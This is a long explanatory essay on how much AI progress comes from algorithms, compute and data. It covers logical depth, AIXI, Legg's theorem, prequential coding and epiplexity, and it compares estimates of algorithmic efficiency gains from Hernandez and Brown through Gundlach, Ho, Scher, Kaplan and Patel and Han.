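Developers therefore only have to find the short training program, and the machine searches for the long list of weights. The short program is still hard to find. Legg concluded that the theory of very general prediction methods is so hard to work with that developing such methods must become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

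### The discovery of the transformer

The transformer is a good example. Eight researchers working at Google published it in 2017, in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". Its central operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of each token available at that position, which gives a set of scores. It divides these by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, to stop them from becoming too large. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and the network mixes the values in those proportions. With a modern library, a programmer can write all this in a few lines.

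Most of the transformer's parts already existed when it was designed. The standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error became widely known in 1986. The LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language work before the transformer, dates from 1997. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer and make very deep networks trainable, followed in 2015. A way of keeping the numbers in each layer to a steady scale came in 2016. The Google team's boldest step was to remove the recurrent part and rely on attention. Measured in lines of code, this would have looked like little progress, or even a step backwards, although the new design needed much less training compute to reach a given quality.

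The team that designed the transformer also had to test it. They tried different numbers of attention heads and key sizes, among other things, and found that using one head per layer instead of eight lowered the translation score by almost a point. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and used about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A 1990 supercomputer doing ten billion operations a second would have needed over 70 years to do the same training. Someone who had thought of the design in 1990 could have tested only a much smaller version, which might not have looked impressive.

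Only part of the time from 1986 to 2017 went into finding this one program, because researchers were also working on many other things and, for much of that period, waiting for faster chips and larger datasets. But the time it takes to write a few hundred lines certainly does not explain the delay.

### Running time and logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed *logical depth*, a measure of how long an object's shortest programs take to produce it. His essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps is at least $s$ bits longer than necessary. Anyone who claims that a deep object arose quickly must therefore add at least $s$ bits of unexplained assumptions.

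| String | Shortest known kind of program | Running time | Deep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | A loop that prints 0 | Very short | No |
| A million coin tosses | A full listing | Very short | No |
| The second million digits of pi | Calculate pi, skip the first million digits, print the next | Longer | Possibly |
| The weights of AlphaZero | The rules of the game and the training method | Thousands of chip-hours | Probably |

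Bennett uses the first three examples. He notes that nobody has proved the digits of pi to be deep, because a faster short program might exist. The same caution applies to AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as their example of a short program that produces large weights, and point out that knowing the algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

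An object may be less deep than its age suggests. Bennett's example is an old rock, whose uneventful history a computer could simulate quickly. Similarly, the compute a laboratory used to produce a model doesn't show how much was necessary, since a better method might have produced an equally capable model with far less.

Developers can avoid repeating a long computation by storing its result. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, compares a model's weights to advice computed in advance. Training takes months, but the finished model answers in seconds or minutes. For GPT-3, producing one token takes about 350 billion operations, roughly a trillionth of the training run. Reusing the training this way requires storing all the weights.

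Bennett also calls an object *cryptic* if it is hard to work out from the object a short program that produces it. AlphaZero's weights are probably cryptic, since someone who had only the weights would struggle to reconstruct the training method. Brains may be cryptic too, which would explain why neuroscientists who study finished brains have not been able to write down the inherited design, even if it is short, as the genome argument suggests.

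### AIXI

The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI adds actions and rewards. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

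Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step the agent plans for. The final sum covers every program $q$ that responds to the actions with exactly those observations and rewards, and so could be the agent's surroundings. Each program has a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The rest of the formula calculates the expected total reward of each action over all possible futures and selects the action with the highest.

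No computer can run AIXI. Computing the final sum requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the right output, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever do so. Hutter also described a version that is limited to programs of up to $l$ bits, each run for at most $t$ steps. It needs on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps for every action, or about $10^{33}$ for programs of up to 100 bits and a thousand steps each. Because AIXI's definition is so short, a forecaster who judged difficulty by length alone would have concluded in 2000 that the problem was almost solved.

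### What Legg's theorem implies

If AIXI is too expensive, perhaps a different short program could be both powerful and practical. Legg proved a limit on this hope. In his setting, a predictor reads an infinite sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next. It *learns* the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor $p$ that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must satisfy

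$$K(p) > n - c$$

for some constant $c$, however much time and data it has.

Every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. We can build such a sequence one bit at a time, always writing the opposite of the bit the predictor outputs. The predictor gets every bit wrong, but the sequence can be described by the predictor plus a few instructions for reversing its predictions.

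Two of Legg's other results make this much less of a problem for Yudkowsky and Carmack than it sounds. First, at every level of complexity, there are some sequences that a simple predictor can learn. For example, a program that always guesses 0 eventually succeeds on a long random string followed by endless zeros. Second, a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute once $n$ is large enough. It does this by running every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and following the first that fits the sequence so far. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and an AI is unlikely to need to predict them. However, the short predictor is too slow to be useful, because its fiftieth guess could take about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps.

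Training also changes what counts as the predictor. If $p$ is an untrained learning program, Legg's limit applies to the length of its code, and the weights it builds up while reading the sequence don't count. If $p$ is a model that has already trained on other data, its weights are part of it, and

$$K(\text{trained model}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + c$$

for a constant $c$ (with the random seed counted as part of the code). A few kilobytes of code can thus turn into a predictor with gigabytes of complexity, provided that the data supplies it. Legg's theorem does not require people to write all that complexity themselves.

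### Sending a dataset with a model

How much comes from the code and how much from the data? One way to compare them is *prequential coding*, a method of compressing a dataset by training a model on it. The sender and the receiver start with the same training code and the same random seed, and so with the same untrained model. They then repeat these steps:

1. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave probability $P$ costs $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, so a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and 1/1,000 costs about 10.
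2. The receiver uses the same predictions to decode it.
3. Both train their copies on that piece, which keeps the copies identical.

At the end, the receiver has both the dataset and the trained model, without anyone sending its weights. In an early test on images of handwritten digits, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compressed the labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size.

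For an illustration at a larger scale, suppose that the training code takes up 1 megabyte and the dataset has $10^{12}$ tokens, which cost 2.5 bits each on average over the run. The data then takes

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2.5}{8} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 310 gigabytes. The code is about three millionths of the total.

The code still matters. If changing a few lines reduced the average encoding length by 0.01 bits per token, the message would shrink by 1.25 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the length of the whole program.

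The total also exaggerates how much the model learns from the data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that prequential coding has to record every unpredictable detail, so even a perfect predictor would need bits to encode a novelist's choice of a character's name. To estimate what the model has learned, researchers usually subtract the length of the same data encoded with the finished model. If that length were 2.4 bits per token in the example, the difference would be 12.5 gigabytes, still 12,500 times the size of the code.

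Finzi and colleagues consider this subtraction useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. The proof doesn't cover the language model in the example, which still needs 2.4 bits per token and so doesn't fit its training data that closely.

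Qiu and colleagues use a stricter method in which a student model generates candidate training texts and a stronger teacher model selects which one it trains on. The message contains only the index of each selected text. The indices take very few bits when the two models nearly agree, because almost any candidate will do. With this method, models trained on 20 tokens per weight compress to about one bit per weight, and larger models need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

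The method also shows that a message's length can be a poor guide to how much computing it takes to produce or use. Rebuilding the student from its message would take about as much computing as ordinary training, but producing the message could take exponentially many proposals. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated its length without writing it out.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

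Kolmogorov complexity treats AlphaZero's weights as containing almost nothing beyond the rules and the training method, because it ignores running time. Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure that fits learners with limited compute, and called it *epiplexity*. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among all programs that run within the limit, where $P(X)$ is the probability that a program gives to the data. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the expected cost of the data that it can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of $P^*$, and so measures the structure that is worth learning. Random data has almost none, since no program helps to predict it, and a string of zeros has almost none because a tiny program predicts it completely.

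Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In one experiment they used rows of cells that are either on or off and change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, all about equally short. A language model had to predict the row after 48 steps:

- With rule 15 it soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn.
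- With rule 30 it made no progress, because the result looked random to it.
- With rule 54 it kept improving as it trained, and its epiplexity was high.

Programs of nearly the same length had thus produced data with very different amounts to learn.

Epiplexity also differs between kinds of real data. Finzi and colleagues compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess game records and small images. Text had the most learnable structure and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact colour of each pixel. Epiplexity was only a tiny part of the total in every case, and it doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

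More compute can also make the best program shorter. In another test with rule 54, a model that predicted the final row directly learned more and more about the rule's moving patterns and how they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that model had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. Finzi and colleagues don't expect this to happen with natural data at any realistic level of compute. They accept that simulating basic physics might in principle replace much of what a model learns from text or images, but say the simulation would need too much computing for any real learner to use.

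## How much progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute

Language models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use it more efficiently. To separate the two effects, researchers choose a level of performance that an older model reached, work out how much less training compute a newer model needs to reach it, and call the reduction algorithmic progress. If a 2024 model took $10^{24}$ operations to reach some score and a 2025 model matches it with $2.5 \times 10^{23}$, efficiency has risen fourfold in a year.

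Algorithmic progress in this sense is the improvement left over after accounting for compute, so it includes any error in the compute estimates. Part of it is also better data, which contributed more than changes to the model in the small-scale tests in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

### One year of effective compute

Effective compute is $E = C \times A$, where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is efficiency relative to the base year. If a laboratory increases its training compute fivefold in one year and makes its methods three times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of $5 \times 3 = 15$.

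Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. Compute's share is $\ln 5 / \ln 15$, or 59%, and algorithms' share is 41%.

In the formula, $A$ is the same for small and large training runs. Most estimates of algorithmic progress make this simplification, and it matters a great deal.

### Estimates from past models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained newer networks to the same accuracy as AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and counted the operations each one needed. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

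Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023, because retraining hundreds of language models would cost too much. They fitted equations that predicted a model's loss from its size, amount of training data and year of publication, and credited algorithms with the improvement that size and data did not explain. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the total reduction as about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used rose about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for nearly two-fifths of the combined growth.

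This method can't easily separate the effect of the year from the effect of compute, because newer models also tend to be bigger. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this bias might cut the estimated total to about a tenth.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the problem by comparing models that differ in compute but not in method. First they needed a measure of capability that works over many years, since models soon score near 100% on most benchmarks. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed models and benchmarks on one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. They then assumed that

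$$S = k \ln C + b$$

where $S$ is a model's capability, $k$ is how strongly capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data. The average value of $k$ was 0.168. Knowing $k$, they could calculate $b$ for other models, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by

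$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

So the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, though the estimate ranges from no fall to 50-fold, mainly because $k$ is so uncertain. Each generation supplied only four models. The estimate is 4-fold with Llama 2 alone and 20-fold with Llama 3.1 alone. When $k$ is low, extra compute does little for capability, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, and got about 9-fold.

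The central estimate passes a rough check. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If algorithms supplied 0.30 of that, compute supplied the other 0.25, which corresponds to compute growing by a factor of $e^{0.25/0.168}$, or 4.4, a year. This is close to the direct estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, a factor of 4.1 a year. On these figures, slightly more than half of the rise in capability came from algorithms.

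In November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. In December, Aaron Scher published much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong. For each level of capability, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it so far. He found that the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the levels.

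Scher measured how quickly developers catch up to a level others have already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a better one. The small model's compute total then leaves out the compute used for the better model, so Ho and colleagues excluded such models.

Critics also objected that Scher's result depends on a few inefficient models. Suppose the first model to reach a score used $10^{25}$ operations, and a year later another reached it with $2 \times 10^{23}$, an apparent 50-fold gain. If a careful team could have built the first model with $2 \times 10^{24}$, methods improved only tenfold, and the remaining factor of five came from waste in the first model.

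| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Recent language models | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across 38 benchmarks | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
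| Scher (2025) | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold |

Later estimates are higher, but that doesn't show that progress has sped up, because each covers something different. A forecaster who needs an estimate for leading models could reasonably use three to six, with wide margins.

### Removing one innovation at a time

All these estimates start from finished models and infer how much the methods must have improved. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements themselves. They took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The components included:

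- the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input;
- the way the model encodes the position of each word;
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network to a steady scale;
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the weights;
- the optimizer.

Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. The individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, the older recurrent network, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a complete modern transformer with an LSTM.

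They then included other people's estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token, might give a 2-fold gain. Better datasets might give 3-fold, and better tokenizers 1.6-fold. With these included, the innovations they could identify give a total gain of about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate.

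### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that they had looked for the gain at the wrong scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million, and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. In both cases it followed the form

$$L - 1.9 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The transformer's advantage grows as $C^{0.39}$ and more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss that small runs could reach, and already 29-fold at a lower one.

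A transformer with older versions of four components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The later refinements therefore help about equally at every scale tested. The switch from LSTMs to transformers helps more in larger training runs.

The other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and data should grow in equal proportion. For a tenfold increase in compute, the two recommendations are:

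| Recommendation | Increase in weights | Increase in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |

GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per weight, while the Chinchilla results suggest about twenty. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model of about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens. OpenAI would have had to change only a few settings in the training program, but it would also have had to collect more text. Following the 2020 advice wastes more compute at larger scales, because its recommendations move further from Chinchilla's.

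Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

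The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenizers, small uncounted innovations, or errors in the extrapolation could explain some of the difference.

Those errors could be large. The 2023 figure involves tens of thousands of times more compute than the biggest experimental runs, so a slight change in the exponents changes the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, holding the loss at $10^{16}$ operations to its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

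The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM might have kept up for longer. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They mention that researchers long thought a simple optimizer was unsuitable for transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

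### When growing compute looks like better algorithms

If an innovation helps more at larger scales, measured algorithmic progress can continue after people stop inventing. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and never improved it, but had increased their training compute about fourfold every year, each year's model would have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin than the last. Someone comparing the models with LSTMs would have reported steady algorithmic progress, although only the amount of compute had changed.

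Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models. As training runs get larger, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. But they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the same models show no growth in that comparison. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless its author says which older method it is measured against and how much compute the comparison assumes.

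This also means that small developers have gained far less from algorithmic progress than large ones. At $10^{16}$ operations, that progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain over about ten years, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better hardware over a similar period.

Growing compute budgets may explain much of what looks like algorithmic progress over time, so old trends may be a poor guide to future progress. The transformer still mattered, because the extra compute would have achieved much less if it had gone into LSTMs. But without that compute, the transformer would have been only a modest improvement. Since each made the other more valuable, any percentage split between them depends partly on how the researcher divides up their joint gains.

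### Kaplan's statement

Kaplan, whose 2020 advice the Chinchilla results corrected, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

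That limit is about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3, it would have reached about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations by 2026, fifteen times the limit. Anthropic evidently made leading models without keeping up with that trend.

The opening comment of *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes post-training, so the company did not stay under the limit just by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that Kaplan's "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

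An upper limit also can't show by itself that algorithms contributed more than compute. If one model used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and its predecessor used $10^{25}$, both would be under the limit, yet compute would have grown eightfold. To check Kaplan's judgement, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model and its predecessor used.

His disclosure does show a problem with outside estimates of algorithmic progress, which often rely on guesses about how much compute closed laboratories use. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and now thinks several of them used less than $10^{26}$. If methods improve sixfold a year, overestimating a model's compute threefold misses about seven months of algorithmic progress, since $\ln 3 / \ln 6$ is 0.61 of a year. The published rates are too low if outsiders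 overestimated compute by a larger factor for recent models than for old ones, though the same error in every model would leave the estimated rate unchanged.

Estimates of algorithmic progress could also differ greatly depending on whether they hold pre-training loss or benchmark scores fixed. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that pre-training loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability have not sped up as much.

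Efficiency gains also weaken laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations could miss some highly capable models, and that the company has recommended $10^{25}$ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

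### How far the two accounts are compatible

Kaplan and Gundlach mostly describe different things. Gundlach and colleagues studied pre-training methods from 2012 to 2023, while Kaplan was writing about recent models, whose gains come partly from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost more to run. They don't include this gain in their total.

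Kaplan's claim is also compatible with scale-dependent innovations. A company that trains models on $10^{25}$ operations gets nearly the full benefit of methods that work best on large runs. Gundlach and colleagues' findings imply that someone using a millionth of that compute would get much less from the same methods.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that the length of the period compared also matters. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If runs grow from one size to the other over a decade, researchers could mistake that difference for algorithmic progress. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.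 Scale dependence would then inflate the companies' figures only slightly. If his guess is right, Kaplan can be correct about recent years even if growing compute explains much of the measured progress since 2012.

Kaplan's figure also leaves out the compute that went into finding better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

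$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by AI systems as well as people. Under this formula, a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments with the same labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are only one modeller's choice, but it is still true that an efficient model may need little compute to train because its developers used a lot of compute to test ideas beforehand.

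The two accounts differ most over what would happen if training runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress might slow substantially, because scale-dependent innovations would stop becoming more valuable and new ones would be harder to notice. McCandlish expects that capabilities could improve even faster without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. A direct test would be to train a new model each year on $10^{25}$ operations, using the best methods then available. If the models kept improving quickly, McCandlish's view would look much stronger. The sixfold estimate can't show which view is right, because Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress is the same at every scale.

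### How few lines a large gain can take

An efficiency gain can be large without adding much code. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, shows this clearly because the code behind every record is open. Contestants race to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Since everyone uses the same text, nobody can win by collecting better data.

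The starting point was a Python program from Karpathy's llm.c project, which trained a model in 45 minutes on 10 billion tokens. By early 2025 the record was about three minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, which is 15 times faster and uses about one-fourteenth as much text. An early version of Jordan's program needed only half as many tokens as Karpathy's, and its code was about half as long.

Some of the improvements are tiny edits. One squares the output of the activation function, which takes a single line. Another starts certain weights at zero instead of at random values. A bigger change was Muon, a new optimizer that cut the record from about 31 minutes to 25. An ordinary update to a matrix of weights tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them. It scales the proposed update $X$ to a standard size, and then repeats one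 calculation five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{T})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{T})^2X$$

The function that does this takes about a dozen lines of Python.

The 15-fold gain partly reflects a starting program that nobody had tuned for speed, and some later records came from using the chips better, not from learning more per operation. Contestants also tried many ideas that failed, which they could afford because each attempt is cheap. At $24 an hour, the chip rental price that Karpathy's nanochat assumes, a 45-minute run costs $18 and a three-minute run costs $1.20.

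A contest on such a small model can't reveal an innovation that helps only in large runs, and a trick that wins there may be useless elsewhere. But in 2025 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot successfully used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the model in the speedrun. Moonshot's researchers first had to add a step that limits the scores inside the attention mechanism, because with Muon these scores could grow until training became unstable. They discovered this only when they tried Muon on much larger models.

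## How much of algorithmic progress is better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data because the researchers who make them usually know little about a model's training text. The efficiency term in effective compute really has two parts:

$$A = A_{\text{methods}} \times A_{\text{data}}$$

If a laboratory's efficiency rises sixfold in a year, better methods may have tripled it and better data doubled it, or better data may account for the whole gain. The estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold in both cases. Some researchers also include the number of training tokens, but this counts a token of spam the same as one from a physics textbook. An estimate that combines methods and data is good enough for someone who only wants to know how fast compute requirements are falling, but it doesn't show who did the work, what it cost or whether it can continue.

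The way an estimate measures performance also affects how much of the gain from better data it includes. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better training data lowers loss on a fixed collection of text only a little but raises benchmark scores a lot. If so, the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023, which used loss, includes little of the gain from better data, while the later estimate of sixfold a year, which used benchmarks, may include a great deal of it.

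### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) claims that data accounts for a large part of what forecasters had called algorithmic progress over the previous three years or so. From his experience in the field, he could name few new algorithms that had a large effect. The main exceptions were mid-training (an extra stage between pre-training and post-training) and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and he thought both depended heavily on their datasets.

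Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which is far more capable although he considers the architecture and training setup practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on barely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of model-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark questions. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

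Millidge also pointed to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believed most of it came from AI laboratories. Doctors and other specialists write questions and worked answers for this data. He saw this as a return to expert systems, older programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, except that the specialists now supply examples. He took the need for so much expert labour as a sign that models still lacked the core of learning, so he expected human-level AI somewhat later.

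Millidge offers no measurements and calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3's dataset was also bigger than Llama 2's, so the comparison mixes quality with quantity. He proposes a better test: train an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Patel and Han ran a test of this kind in 2026. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with up to $10^{19}$ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a classifier picked from a crawl of the whole web as likely to improve a model.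 Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

At $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains, so the two overlap. Data's share of the joint gain, on a logarithmic scale, therefore depends on which change comes first. It is 92% if the data changes first and 52% if the recipe does, since that leaves about fourfold for data. Even the lower share supports Millidge at this scale.

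Which dataset does best also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with simple general questions. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a benchmark of legal reasoning.

### Experiments with fixed training code

Other researchers have kept the training program the same and changed only the data. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed adult sites, non-English text, near-duplicates and pages that failed simple rules. One rule discards a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which catches many menus and keyword lists. To test each step, they trained models with 1.71 billion weights on 28 billion or 350 billion tokens. Three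 rules they devised themselves removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the models' average score by about 1%.

The tests also showed that removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better than removing them across all the snapshots together. The team had tried the second method first. It looked like good practice, but it deleted 90% of one snapshot from 2013, and the 10% that survived was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and badly formatted pages.

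The resulting collection, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens. For a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, the team had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages for educational value and trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. Keeping only the pages that the classifier rated highly left 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on these pages instead raised scores on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. But the resulting model was generally worse at predicting ordinary web text, as Byrnes's point about loss would suggest.

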